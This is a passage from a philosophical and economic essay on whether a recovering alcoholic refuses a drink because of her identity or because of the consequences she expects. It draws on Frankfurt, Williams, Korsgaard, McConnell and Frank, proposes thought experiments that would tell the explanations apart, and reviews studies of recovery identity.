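Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, offers a different reason for leaving the wine out of the comparison. He starts from people's ability to step back from their desires and either accept or disown them. Someone who accepts a desire gives it a place in her order of preferences, however low, while someone who disowns it gives it no place at all. Frankfurt imagines a man who suddenly feels a desire to kill his beloved son. Frankfurt thinks the man has no reason to do it, and that it would be preposterous to say he has a weak reason that is outweighed by stronger ones. In the same way, a woman who disowns her craving leaves the 60 out entirely instead of subtracting 15 from it.

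The wine case is harder for Frankfurt than the murder case because the woman would enjoy the wine, while nothing about killing his son would be good for the man. She can admit that she would enjoy it and still disown her craving. Frankfurt accepts that a disowned desire can still move someone to act, as a tyrant can rule without any right to. His argument is about whether the woman has a reason to drink, and she could drink without having one.

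In earlier essays Frankfurt described a stronger constraint, volitional necessity, in which a person cares about something so much that she can't bring herself to act against it. His best-known example is Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other." Luther was able to back down. Talmadge's *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* quotes Frankfurt's explanation that Luther lacked "not the power to forbear, but the will". Another example is a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and then finds that she can't do it. She had already weighed the options, so her refusal doesn't look like the result of weighing them. But perhaps she underestimated how much the loss would hurt until the time came.

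An alcoholic might say "I can't stop drinking" one year and "I can't drink" a few years later. In the first case, she may feel that a craving has defeated her. The second can express volitional necessity, a constraint that comes from what she herself cares about. *Book review*, an online summary of Frankfurt's essays, notes that people under volitional necessity don't typically feel that something has overcome their will.

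Talmadge, who has long experience of treating addictions, thinks that an alcoholic who succeeds in Alcoholics Anonymous undergoes a "volitional shift". Alcohol no longer controls him, and he is constrained instead by the thought "Today I will remain sober". But that sounds more like a resolution he renews each morning than something he can't help. Talmadge also says that people wish to be free of craving because they know drinking would ruin their health and happiness. Expected consequences may therefore have produced the constraint, even if the woman at the wedding no longer thinks about them.

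Frankfurt argues that people need such limits, because without them their decisions would be arbitrary and their wills too empty to be autonomous. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* rejects this, arguing that people can care about things autonomously while remaining able to do otherwise. If that is right, the woman could be wholly committed to sobriety and still be able to take the glass.

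Bernard Williams had a slightly different idea of what people mean by "I can't". In *Practical Necessity* (1981), he described it as a conclusion they reach by deliberating. He thought that what someone must do is her only option, rather than just the best of several, which is what she ought to do. *Moral Incapacity* (1993) distinguishes these incapacities from ordinary ones. A man who is terrified of heights may try to cross a bridge and fail, but a woman whose character rules out drinking doesn't find that out by trying to drink. She thinks about it and realises that she isn't going to. If she then knowingly drank, she would show that she had been able to all along.

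Williams also thought that some options should not come up at all. We would feel uneasy, he wrote, with a man who said, while discussing business rivals with colleagues, that of course they could have the rivals killed, but should set that aside from the start. The woman can hardly avoid noticing the wine when a waiter is holding it out to her, but she can rule it out without asking how good it would be.

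For Christine Korsgaard, identity also explains why some reasons have authority over a person. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she defines a practical identity as a description under which someone values herself and finds her life worth living. A person might value herself as a mother, a citizen or a friend, and perhaps as someone who is sober. Korsgaard argues that our obligations come from such identities, because someone who acts against them risks no longer being that person. Akerlof and Kranton count self-image among the things a person values, whereas Korsgaard treats a practical identity as the standpoint from which a person decides what is worth valuing, so that person can't simply weigh it against other things she values.

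Korsgaard recognises that the sturdiness of identities creates a difficulty. Identities are fairly sturdy, and when a person knows she can briefly act against hers and then return to it, a small violation can be very tempting. This is the problem of one last binge again. If the woman is sure she would still be a sober person after one glass, she can't refuse it on the grounds that it would end her sober identity. She needs another reason to think this glass matters, such as the precedent it would set.

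### What happens as the reward rises

Identity can act as a payoff that makes an option worth less or as a limit that rules the option out. One way to tell these apart is to make drinking more and more rewarding. Suppose the groom's rich uncle offers the woman money to join in the toast and keeps doubling his offer. If identity is a payoff and she would lose 15 in self-image, she will drink once the money adds more than 5 to the value of the wine. If identity is a limit, she will refuse however much he offers.

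But she might have accepted twice whatever she refused, so no number of refusals can prove that she has ruled out drinking, although accepting once would show that money could move her. How she refuses may tell us more. Someone weighing the offers should hesitate longer as they approach her price and may want to know how high they will go, while someone who has ruled out drinking has no reason to be interested. This evidence isn't decisive either, because in Bénabou and Tirole's taboo model someone weighing the offers would also avoid asking.

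An economist could try to represent a limit as a utility of minus infinity. That works for the uncle's offers, but it fails when there is any risk. If the woman assigns that utility to swallowing alcohol, even a one-in-a-million chance of sherry in the trifle gives eating it an expected utility of minus infinity. She would have to refuse the trifle, and she would have no reason to prefer a small risk to a large one. Someone who says "I can't drink" rules out knowingly drinking alcohol, but may well accept a small risk of swallowing it by accident.

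The economist could assign the infinitely low value only to knowingly drinking. If that included drinking on later occasions, the woman would have to avoid every party where she might conceivably give in, whatever else she missed. The value must therefore apply only to the choice she is making now. With that change, the model predicts the same choice as treating her identity as a limit. The remaining difference is whether she works out a value for drinking and finds it infinitely low, or doesn't work out a value at all.

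Another problem is that the woman would surely drink if a gunman threatened to shoot the bride unless she did. One could conclude that she would always have drunk for a large enough reward, and that saving a life was large enough. Defenders of limits could answer that she only ever ruled out drinking for pleasure, money or company. Her limit would then apply to which rewards count in favour of drinking, so she would drink to save a life but never for any amount of pleasure. This prediction differs from the one made under a payoff model, where enough of one good can make up for a lack of another. But defenders have to say in advance which rewards count, because if they redraw the limit every time someone crosses it, nothing she does could count against it.

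### Identity as a self-narrative

The philosopher Crispin Sartwell has written that he could have done otherwise every time he raised a bottle to his lips, and that he did "what my identity and history demanded". By this account, his identity led him to drink, much as the identity of the woman at the wedding leads her to refuse a drink she could take.

McConnell (2016), in *Narrative Self-Constitution and Recovery from Addiction*, uses Sartwell's remark to argue that people's stories about themselves influence what they do, apart from their desires and intentions. A self-narrative is a person's attempt to make sense of events in her life by connecting them through causes, purposes or themes. She interprets her past, imagines a future that would follow from it, and tries to live that future out. Given the story so far, some futures make more sense than others, and people are inclined to do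 what makes sense. McConnell calls this inclination narrative momentum.

Narrative momentum can keep someone addicted. McConnell imagines a man who explains his failed attempts to quit, his cravings and his thefts by thinking of himself as a hopeless drug addict. He can make sense of selling drugs more easily than getting a job, because hopeless addicts don't hold down jobs. Even if someone convinces him that a job is available, getting it won't seem like something that would happen to him. If he gives up the idea that he is hopeless, he also has to find another explanation for why he lied and stole. McConnell thinks this is why such beliefs are much harder to change than ordinary mistakes.

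Other people help maintain the story a person tells about himself. They expect it to follow a familiar plot, such as the addict who has to hit rock bottom before he can recover, and they doubt it if it doesn't. The longer they confirm his story, the more he takes it as a fact about himself. By the same reasoning, friends who have known a woman as sober for six years help her stay sober. But at the wedding she is sitting among strangers, who don't know she is sober and wouldn't be surprised to see her drink a glass of wine.

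McConnell supports the theory with two first-hand accounts of recovery. Isabel, whose mother died when she was eleven, became addicted to opiates and relapsed repeatedly. In her last round of treatment, a social worker suggested that her early losses made her feel later ones more strongly. Isabel had seen only disgrace in her drug use, but she came to see it as a long struggle with grief. McConnell argues that she could form workable plans only after her story changed. That may be true, but she had also learned what triggered her drug use, which would help anyone plan. She was also afraid of dying and leaving her daughter, who was about to turn ten, without a mother. That is a fear of consequences, even if her new story strengthened it.

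Kate had been proud of her skill with drugs and of being streetwise. She stopped using hard drugs after meeting a partner who didn't use them, and later had a daughter and began to study. Even so, she felt like a sell-out, and she was tempted to go back to her old habits because they were all she knew. McConnell points out that she had already replaced her old intentions with new ones, so a theory based only on plans can't easily explain why she felt this way. Kate had a poppy tattooed on her thigh in memory of what she had been through, and joined the board of an organisation that provides needle exchanges. Over time she became comfortable as an "ex-user". She had stopped using hard drugs well before she saw herself this way, so a new story about oneself may do more to help people stay off drugs than to make them stop.

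Both women were looking back after they had recovered. People who rewrote their stories and still relapsed may be just as common, and two successful cases can't show how often a new story helps.

A self-narrative limits choice less strictly than volitional necessity does. McConnell says the story so far leaves several plausible continuations, and the person tries to enact the one she values most. A recovering alcoholic's story leaves at least two, since relapsing at a wedding after six good years is a familiar plot. She still has to choose between them, and expected utility could explain how she does it. People can also make an unlikely continuation plausible with enough work. One could therefore treat the effort, and the feeling of being false to oneself, as disutility. Akerlof and Kranton already allow for this when they argue that people may behave self-destructively to bolster their sense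 of self. McConnell's account adds an explanation of where this disutility comes from and why telling someone the facts often fails to reduce it.

These explanations usually treat the woman's identity as something she already has when the tray arrives. Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, argues that one important kind of identity, a person's unity as an agent, doesn't exist before her selves at different times share a practical standpoint, meaning a common view of what to do and why. The unity and the sharing come about together. People can think and act only in the present, and the mere passage of time threatens to make them strangers to their earlier and later selves. Having the same body and memories isn't enough to prevent this. If Ferrero is right, the woman's refusal is partly what makes her a single agent who is committed to sobriety, and it would be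 circular to explain the refusal by that unity alone.

The four meanings of "she refuses because of who she is" differ as follows.

| Meaning of identity | What the agent represents | Does it trade off against other goods? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payoff | A category, its rules, and a loss for breaking them | Yes, at a price | She refuses just as often when she stops caring about the category |
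| A belief worth protecting | An uncertain estimate of her own character | Yes, according to how much the act would reveal and how much she minds | She refuses just as firmly when drinking would tell her nothing new about herself |
| A limit | A set of acts or reasons that she rules out | No, within the limit | She drinks for a large enough amount of a reward she was supposed to have ruled out |
| A self-narrative | A story linking her past to the futures that would make sense | Partly, since she can work to make another future plausible | Her story changes but her drinking doesn't, or her drinking changes for good while her story stays the same |

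## Testing the argument from the recovering alcoholic

*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* uses the recovering alcoholic to argue that accounts like Ainslie's leave something out. A research fellow wrote it at MATS, a programme for research on AI alignment, governance and security, with Richard Ngo as mentor, and MATS (2026) showed the work as a poster at its March symposium. Most of the essay is about how the time-slices of one agent can fail to trust each other, and the alcoholic appears in a single paragraph. In the essay's description, sobriety has become part of who she is, and drinking would bring on an "existential crisis". She doesn't feel that the value of her sober streak comes from how a lapse would change her predictions about herself. The essay concludes that there should be a simpler model of such people, based on identity, and that it would probably also need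 less computation.

Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. When a recovering alcoholic refuses a drink, she is aware of a conflict with her identity, and not of a forecast about her later choices.
2. What she is aware of is what makes her refuse.
3. Forecasting her later choices, as a player forecasts an opponent's moves, takes too much thought to be what people usually do.
4. Consulting a self-model takes less thought and makes for a simpler theory.

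The essay offers its conclusion as a hunch, and its premises support two different claims. The recovering alcoholic's experience is evidence about what causes her to refuse. The effort of thinking is a reason to prefer one model to another, but a model could require very little thinking and still not describe how anyone decides.

### What the woman notices

The description of her experience is plausible, since few people at a wedding think about the credibility of their future sobriety. But Ainslie never said they did, and his account also allows that the woman may notice only that she isn't someone who drinks.

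Other recovering alcoholics do think about the consequences of drinking. Some treatment programmes teach them to "play the tape forward", which means imagining the rest of the night and the week that would follow a first drink. The essay cites no interviews with alcoholics or studies of them, and its description may suit a woman six years sober better than one six weeks sober, who can easily remember what happened last time she drank.

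The existential crisis would come after the drink, so it is one of the drink's consequences. If it would lower the woman's utility by more than 20 the next day, it would deter her just as a fine would, and expected utility would explain her refusal. The essay offers a rival explanation only if the conflict itself stops her, whatever she expects to feel afterwards. She may not be able to tell which is stopping her, because dread of a crisis could feel much the same as a sense that drinking is out of the question.

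Even when people describe their experience accurately, they can be wrong about what caused their choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Most people in the cold-water experiment were similarly unaware that they had been trying to produce good news about their hearts. A woman could also protect her reputation with herself without noticing.

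In a footnote, *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* acknowledges that it draws a "tenuous connection" between reasoning that isn't conscious and reasoning that doesn't happen. This weakens the inference from the recovering alcoholic's experience to the cause of her refusal, but it doesn't show that she makes forecasts. Anyone who thinks she makes them unconsciously needs evidence. The most obvious evidence would be that she takes the drink when the forecast no longer gives her a reason to refuse.

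### What a forecast costs and what an identity contains

A full forecast would take more calculation than anyone does when a waiter offers them a drink. If the woman can drink or abstain on each of thirty evenings, there are more than a billion possible sequences. Each evening, she also has to predict her later choices, which will themselves depend on her predictions about the evenings after them.

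Ainslie's bargain needs much less. The woman only has to estimate roughly how much one drink would lower her confidence. With ten evenings at stake, what matters is whether the drop is more than 28 percentage points, so if she thinks it is about 60, she doesn't need to be precise. She may also have made this judgment years ago. Someone who remembers that seven eights are 56 doesn't add up the eights again, and a woman who concluded in her first month that one drink was too dangerous can just remember not to drink. She might remember that conclusion as "I'm a sober person."

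The essay's own account of identity also depends on a forecast. The woman feels compelled to respect her self-model and believes that her later selves will probably respect it too. According to the essay, a shared identity should require less reasoning because this stops the regress of beliefs about beliefs after two steps. That seems right, but her belief about her later selves is still a prediction. The argument needs that prediction because the essay compares the self-model to a Schelling fence, and there is little point in defending a fence tonight if she expects to abandon it next week. A woman who finds the thought of drinking unbearable, however, would refuse tonight whatever she expected of next week. The Schelling fence and the existential crisis therefore imply different things about someone who has lost faith in herself.

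A way of deciding can be easy to use without being simple to describe. A multiplication table, for example, is quicker to use than repeated addition but takes longer to write down. Similarly, an identity may save the woman a lot of effort but give more work to a theorist who wants to predict what she will do, because the theorist has to spell out what the identity contains. This includes whether a sober person can take communion wine, beer labelled alcohol-free that contains half a percent, or morphine after an operation. If she settles new cases by asking what each would do to her, she is forecasting consequences again. She could instead copy other sober people or go by what feels wrong. That would be easy for her, but the theorist would then need to know whom she copies or what she feels.

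The essay's other examples have the same problem. Charlie thinks of herself as hard-working. She ought to go to bed early so she can work well tomorrow, but after a late night and a lax day she feels too guilty to rest, so she stays up again and spoils the next day too. Dean has the same identity and keeps the same hours, but he does so because he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he rested. Their identity doesn't determine when they go to bed, since Charlie could just as well take it as a reason to sleep. Explaining Dean's late nights also requires mentioning his prediction about his own behavior, which is the kind of forecast that identity was supposed to replace.

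People also have to arrive at an identity. Fang and Loury (2004), in *Toward An Economic Theory of Dysfunctional Identity*, treat choosing one as generalising about one's past in a way that highlights its most salient parts. Suppose a woman drank heavily for fifteen years, quit and relapsed four times, and has now been sober for six years. She could see herself as someone who has stopped or as someone who always goes back, and her history fits both. In Fang and Loury's model, a whole group can settle on an identity even though a different one would make some members better off and none worse off. A theory that starts from "she is a sober person" therefore leaves out much of what needs explaining, including how she came to see herself that way. It may still explain well why she doesn't drink on a particular evening, because she chose that identity long before.

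### A feeling that exists because it works

A defender of the consequence explanation can grant that the woman forecasts nothing at the tray, and still argue that consequences might explain why she has a sober identity at all. The economist Robert Frank made this kind of argument about emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises Frank's proposal as saying that emotions act as commitment devices. Guilt can stop people from cheating even when they calculate that they would gain by it, and anger can drive them to punish a cheat even when they would lose more than they gain.

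Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* identifies the difference between immediate self-interest and ultimate reward as the key to Frank's theory. Revenge may bring no immediate gain, but people are wary of cheating someone known to take it. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books gives the milder example of a shopper who refuses to buy a South African melon under apartheid, although it is cheaper and she has heard a seemingly convincing argument that the boycott won't work. Frank thinks selfish calculators do chronically worse than impulsive, emotional people. The reviewer sees an apparent paradox in this, because it implies that people would do better for themselves by not trying to.

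The paradox mostly disappears once we separate why a person has a feeling from why she acts as she does tonight. She may have the feeling because it has benefited her or others, and act simply because she has it. Milton Friedman, also an economist, used a similar idea in 1953 to defend economic models against the complaint that nobody thinks that way. His example was an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls. The player doesn't know them, but he wouldn't be an expert if his shots weren't close to the ones the formulas would give.

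Friedman required only that such a model predict well, which won't satisfy someone who wants to know what goes on in the player's head. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Expected utility might describe the problem that a sober identity solves, while consulting the identity is the procedure. The essay would then be right about the woman at the tray, and consequences would still matter to the history behind her. Ainslie can't easily accept this division, because he thinks she is motivated tonight by what she has at stake tonight, which is a claim about the procedure.

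Natural selection may have given people the capacity for guilt and self-respect, but it didn't give anyone the identity of a recovering alcoholic. The woman may have adopted that identity deliberately in her first year, after seeing it help others. She may also have picked it up gradually, because thinking of herself as sober made it easier to refuse drinks. Or such identities may be common among long-sober people only because people without them relapsed more often. Suppose 100 people quit, and half of them have a sober identity from the start. Six years later, 30 of those 50 are still sober, but only 10 of the others are. Three-quarters of the sober people then have the identity, even if nobody acquired it because of its effects. In that case, its effects explain why it is common among sober people, but not why this woman has it.

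In all these histories, past consequences shaped her attitude to drinking, whereas an expected utility calculation uses the consequences she expects now. The two can differ, because a dread of alcohol that developed when drinking was dangerous for her may last long after the danger has gone.

Frank's theory also suits a trader or a feuding family better than a woman drinking water among strangers. *Emotions as Strategic Signals* (Ross and Dumouchel, 2004) summarizes his thesis as the claim that emotions stop people from going back on threats and promises, reliably enough to support cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma. Much of the benefit in those games comes from the other players, who can count on an honest person's guilt. The woman at the wedding has only her later selves to convince. But Frank also applied his theory to temptation. He argued that people feel guilt at the moment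 of choice, so it can counter a reward that looks too good because it is close. A loss in self-image can do the same, as long as the woman feels it when the tray reaches her.

Ross and Dumouchel argue that Frank's theory commits him to constrained maximisation, Gauthier's view that it is rational to cooperate with people who will cooperate in return, even when one could gain by cheating them. They consider the criticism of constrained maximisation devastating, and ask how much of Frank's theory can be kept if that view is rejected. The woman's dread of drinking raises a similar question. If the dread makes the wine worth less to her, she is choosing what she prefers, which requires no special theory of rationality, but her identity is then just another part of the expected utility calculation. If the dread stops her even though she still values the wine more, she resembles Gauthier's cooperator,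 and his critics would call her irrational. She might still refuse the wine, because their criticism concerns what a rational person would do, and people don't always act rationally.

### Five unusual drinks

Different explanations of the same refusal can predict different behavior in other circumstances. Imagine three women who each value the wine at 60 and sobriety at 50, and who all refuse at the wedding. Anna refuses because a drink would cut her chance of staying sober through a series of ten evenings by 40 percentage points, a loss she values tonight at 14.5. Beth refuses because knowingly drinking would damage her self-image, a loss she values at 15 and would feel all at once. Clara refuses because she rules out knowingly drinking for pleasure or money.

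| Offer | Anna (later choices) | Beth (self-image) | Clara (a limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drink she will certainly forget | Drinks | Refuses | Refuses |
| A drink on the last evening of her life | Drinks | Drinks | Refuses |
| A drink she takes unknowingly | Has set no precedent | Has lost no self-image | Has broken no limit |
| A drink with a pill that removes all risk of relapse | Drinks | Refuses | Refuses |
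| A steadily rising payment for drinking | Drinks for more than 4.5 | Drinks for more than 5 | Refuses every offer |

The forgotten drink is a fair test only if it leaves no other trace, such as a hangover, a witness, or a craving that outlasts the memory. Anna then has no reason to refuse, because her later selves will know nothing about it, unless she reasons like someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In that case, while still at the tray, she would take being about to drink as evidence that she will also drink on evenings she does remember, and she would refuse. Beth's choice depends largely on how long the pain would last. A crisis lasting weeks could easily deter her at an ordinary wedding, but if she will have forgotten the cause by morning, she may have only a few bad hours to fear.

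If Beth is offered the drink on the last evening of her life, staying sober brings her no benefit, because the 50 was the value at the tray of a benefit that would arrive the next day. She compares 45 for drinking with nothing for refusing, and drinks. She would refuse only if drinking lowered her self-image by more than 60. It might, but she could call herself a sober person whichever she chose. A last evening has a special place in the story of a life, and after six years sober she may care a great deal about dying sober. Or she may think that she gave up alcohol to have a longer and better life, and accept a last glass without feeling that she has betrayed anything.

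In the third case the woman doesn't know her drink is alcoholic, so the test is what she does when she finds out, say halfway through a glass of punch. Anna, Beth and Clara would all put it down. The half she has drunk is no evidence about her will or her character. It could still set off a craving, so a woman who fears the alcohol itself has a reason to worry that Anna doesn't. A woman whose identity rests on an unbroken count of days may be devastated, and may even finish the glass because the count is already broken. This case does little to distinguish explanations based on consequences from those based on identity, but it helps distinguish fear of alcohol from fear of setting a precedent, and the identity "I don't choose to drink" from "I haven't touched alcohol in six years".

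The pill works much like the angel's promise in Monterosso's problem, but it might also change who the woman is. If she can't relapse, perhaps she is no longer an alcoholic, and a rule that alcoholics don't drink no longer applies to her. Beth and Clara would then keep refusing only if they think of themselves as people who never drink. A refusal would still be hard to interpret, because the woman has had six years of practice at disbelieving the thought that one drink would be safe, and she may not trust the pill. It might be better to ask her, on an evening with no drink in sight, whether she wants the pill. Anna would be delighted to have it, since it would remove a danger she faces at every party. Clara has less use for it, unless she suspects her limit could fail.

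Payment alone can hardly distinguish Anna from Beth, because their prices are almost the same, but it works better in combination with the pill. After taking the pill, Anna will drink without being paid, and would even pay up to 10 for the glass, while Beth would still have to be paid more than 5. Suppose a fourth woman would drink for 30 without the pill and for 20 with it. Her worry about later choices then accounts for 10 of her price, and the rest of her resistance comes from something the pill doesn't affect. Many people who refuse a drink probably have both motives, and comparing their prices with and without the pill gives a way to measure how much each contributes.

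If someone offered her a million pounds to join in a toast, accepting would set little precedent for drinking at a barbecue, because she is unlikely to get such an offer again. It also wouldn't tell her much about her character, since most people would be tempted. Both facts should make her more willing to accept. But she might feel worse about selling her sobriety than about giving in to a craving, and then the damage to her self-image could grow with the size of the offer.

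People's intuitions about these cases are not evidence of what anyone would do. If a real woman refused a drink she was certain to forget, that would show only that her refusal didn't depend on what she would remember. She has refused many drinks that she would have remembered, and a feeling she developed then would probably carry over to a drink she would forget. Frank's kind of explanation also predicts this, so the five drinks can't show where her identity came from.

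### When expected utility fits every answer

A theorist who believes that people always maximise expected utility can accommodate any of these answers. If the woman refuses the drink she will forget, the theorist can add a utility for being sober. If she refuses on her last evening, the theorist can make that utility larger than 60. If she then drinks for a modest payment at an ordinary wedding, the theorist can say that sobriety matters more to her when she is dying. If outcomes are described finely enough, as "sober at a wedding" or "sober on an evening she will forget", no outcome appears in two different choices. The theorist can then give a utility of one to every outcome she chooses and zero to every outcome she turns down. This works for any set of answers, including arbitrary ones such as drinking only at weddings with an odd number of guests.

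Many economists wouldn't see this as a defect, because they treat utilities as a summary of preferences. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions of consistency, one can assign numbers to the outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. Because the numbers are derived from her preferences, they can't explain those preferences. Identity isn't a rival to expected utility in this sense, because the numbers reflect all her preferences, including any that come from her identity. The disagreement about the alcoholic is substantive only if "expected utility" means something more specific, such as a process of weighing outcomes, or choices that respond to a stated list of consequences.

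The theory becomes testable again if it allows a single extra value for knowingly staying sober, the same on every occasion. If the woman refuses on the last evening of her life, that value must be more than 60, so at the wedding she should turn down any payment worth less than 50. If she accepts 20, the model is wrong. A theorist can also estimate the value from one choice and use it to predict another. Suppose a woman who isn't worried about her later choices would drink for any payment over 5. Staying sober is then worth an extra 15 to her, so she should drink unpaid whenever she values a wine at more than 65.

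Gambles provide a further check. Suppose half the glasses on a tray contain alcohol-free wine, which Beth values no more than refusing, and nobody can tell which. If her loss of 15 comes from swallowing alcohol, a random glass is worth 47.5 to her, and she should ask for 2.5 to take one, half what she usually asks. If she asks for 5 or more, she seems to object to taking the chance. The theorist may attach the loss to taking chances instead, but must then count the same loss when the chance of alcohol is one in a million.

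The theorist also has to say which differences between evenings matter. The philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two outcomes should count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Dying sober might then count as different from being sober on an ordinary Tuesday, while the number of wedding guests would not matter. This rule restores some of the theory's content, but it relies on a judgement about what is reasonable to care about, and people may disagree about that.

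An identity explanation needs similar restrictions. Otherwise, one can explain the woman's refusal by saying that a sober person wouldn't drink, or her acceptance by saying that even a sober person may toast her sister. Before describing the pill, an interviewer could ask her whether she would still be an alcoholic if she could never relapse, and whether people who aren't alcoholics may drink. Suppose she says that she would no longer be an alcoholic and that people who aren't alcoholics may drink as they like. If she then trusts the pill, wants the wine and still refuses it, something other than her identity as an alcoholic is stopping her.

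## Evidence from people who stop drinking

Psychologists have asked people who gave up alcohol or drugs how they see themselves, and have checked months later how they were doing. Other researchers have paid people to stay sober, or had them record their reactions within minutes of a lapse. These studies don't show a person's motives directly, and no researcher can test those motives by offering a recovering alcoholic a drink she is certain to forget. But some of the results are easier to explain by identity, and others by expected consequences.

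### Whether the identity or the sobriety comes first

Social psychologists have done the most to develop the identity explanation for addiction. They start from the idea that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to. In the Social Identity Model of Recovery, Best and colleagues treat recovery as a change in the groups that matter to a person. Their example is Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), whose members replace the identity of an addict with a new one. Daniel Frings and Ian Albery's Social Identity Model of Cessation Maintenance concerns how such an identity then keeps someone sober. According to Frings and colleagues, the new identity provides support and norms, makes people more confident that they can abstain, affects how they interpret events, and guides automatic behaviour.

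The model overlaps with Ainslie's bargain. If a woman's identity keeps her sober by making her confident that she will go on refusing drinks, Ainslie would attribute her sobriety to that confidence.

Researchers in this field most often cite *Group Membership and Social Identity in Addiction Recovery* (Buckingham, Frings and Albery, 2013), a study of 61 members of AA and Narcotics Anonymous in the UK. Members who favoured the identity "recovering addict" over "addict" had more confidence in their ability to abstain, and the more confident members had been free of drugs for longer. The correlations between identity and the measures of substance use were around 0.3, so identity accounted for roughly 9% of the variation. But the members were reporting relapses from the previous month, year and two years. Someone who relapsed last month has good reason to think of herself as an addict, so the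 relapse could have shaped the identity.

To find out which comes first, researchers have to measure identity and then follow people over time. The same three researchers did this for six weeks with 37 people at a county drug and alcohol charity. Their poster, *Introducing the addiction recovery model of social identification* (Buckingham et al., 2013), reports that a computer test of how readily people associated themselves with "recovering addict" predicted who would relapse, but people's questionnaire answers about their identity did not. With only 37 participants, this could be chance. If it isn't, the identity that protects people may differ from the one they report.

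In a larger, six-month study, *Social identity differentiation predicts commitment to sobriety and wellbeing*, Dingle, Haslam and colleagues (2019) interviewed 307 adults entering five residential treatment communities in Australia. People with a stronger recovery identity on entry were more committed to sobriety six months later, but the correlation was only 0.26. The correlation rose to 0.59 when the researchers used identity at six months instead, measured as how strongly people saw themselves as in recovery minus how strongly they saw themselves as users. Much of the difference probably comes from asking about identity and commitment on the same day. Someone who agrees that "Being in recovery is a central part of who I am" is likely to agree a few minutes later that she is totally committed to staying off alcohol.

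Dingle and colleagues didn't use drinking as an outcome, because 40% of the participants were still living in the communities, where they had to abstain. An earlier study by Dingle's group did include drinking, among 60 people who had left a community about seven months before. The gap between the two identities accounted for 41% of the variation in how often they drank. This is a very large effect, but the researchers again measured identity and drinking at the same time.

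Dingle and colleagues' questionnaire also asked whether people would still see themselves as in recovery after a drink or a drug, and agreeing raised their score. A high scorer may therefore have an identity that is compatible with a lapse, unlike the woman at the wedding, whose identity is supposed to rule one out.

Research on smoking offers a closer parallel, since ex-smokers can say whether they still consider themselves smokers. Tombor, Shahab and colleagues (2015), in *Does non-smoker identity following quitting predict long-term abstinence?*, questioned 574 people in England who had quit within the past year. Only half of those who had quit in the previous week thought of themselves as non-smokers, compared with 87% of those who had gone more than six months without a cigarette. Some of that gap must arise because people who still think of themselves as smokers relapse and drop out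 of the group. But we would also expect a gap if not smoking leads people to see themselves as non-smokers.

Identity also predicted later abstinence. Among the 179 people who answered again three months later, those who had called themselves non-smokers had 2.6 times the odds of still being abstinent. This estimate accounts for how long each person had already abstained. At six months the ratio was 2.1 and no longer statistically significant. Tombor and colleagues took this to mean that the identity protects people only at first. But the two estimates are close, and with 163 people left at six months, the true ratio could have been anywhere from 0.8 to 5.

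The effect of identity may also vary from day to day. In *The effects of dynamic recovery identity on lapse risk* (2025), 94 visitors to recovery centres in Pennsylvania filled in a diary on ten nights. When they had cravings, these were milder on days when they identified more strongly with recovery, particularly if they had been to a meeting that day. Yet people with a stronger recovery identity overall were more likely to have cravings at all. Perhaps those who still crave the drug work harder at the identity because they need it.

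The best test would be to change people's identity and see whether they drink less. Lindgren, Baldwin and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Writing about the future self to shift drinking identity*, with 328 students who drank at hazardous levels. Over three sessions, some wrote about a future self who was a low-risk drinker, and others about a future self who spent less time on a smartphone. Twelve weeks later, the two groups did not differ in how much they drank or in how far they saw themselves as drinkers. Because the writing didn't shift identity, the trial can't show whether a changed identity would have reduced drinking. It does suggest that asking people to imagine a new identity doesn't easily lead them to adopt it.

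There is fairly good evidence that sobriety strengthens a sober identity, and a few small studies suggest that the identity in turn helps people stay sober. Nobody has yet measured identity in people several years sober and followed them to see who started drinking again.

### Stopping without a recovery identity

Many people overcome a serious problem with alcohol or drugs without ever thinking of themselves as "in recovery". Researchers for the US National Recovery Study surveyed a representative sample of adults who said they had once had such a problem and no longer did. Fewer than half considered themselves to be in recovery, and their quality of life was no better than that of people who had dropped the label or never used it (summarised in White, 2018, *Variations in Recovery Identity Adoption*).

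*A UK national study of prevalence and correlates* (Day, Manitsa and colleagues, 2023) repeated the survey with 1,373 people in Britain. *Patterns of remission from alcohol dependence in the United Kingdom* (Cunningham, Schell and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter definition of the problem. Of 3,994 people, it identified 166 who had ever met the criteria for alcohol dependence and now either didn't drink or drank moderately.

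| Group | In recovery now | Formerly | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who resolved an alcohol or drug problem | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| UK adults who resolved an alcohol or drug problem | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| Those in the UK survey who abstained from everything | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| Formerly alcohol-dependent, now abstinent (67 people) | 44% | 7% | 49% |
| Formerly alcohol-dependent, now drinking moderately (99 people) | 11% | 8% | 81% |

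Even among people who were once dependent on alcohol and now don't drink, the group most like the woman at the wedding, more than half don't see themselves as in recovery. People can therefore give up alcohol without a recovery identity. But some other identity may help them abstain. Someone who told Day and colleagues "I gave up overnight and that was the end of it" might think of herself simply as a person who doesn't drink. None of the surveys asked about that, so they are evidence against the need for a recovery identity but not against identity as a general explanation.

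Day and colleagues also asked people why they no longer saw themselves as in recovery. More than half said the problem was behind them, and 14% said they had gone back to drinking or drug use. That 14% seem to have relapsed before they stopped seeing themselves as in recovery.

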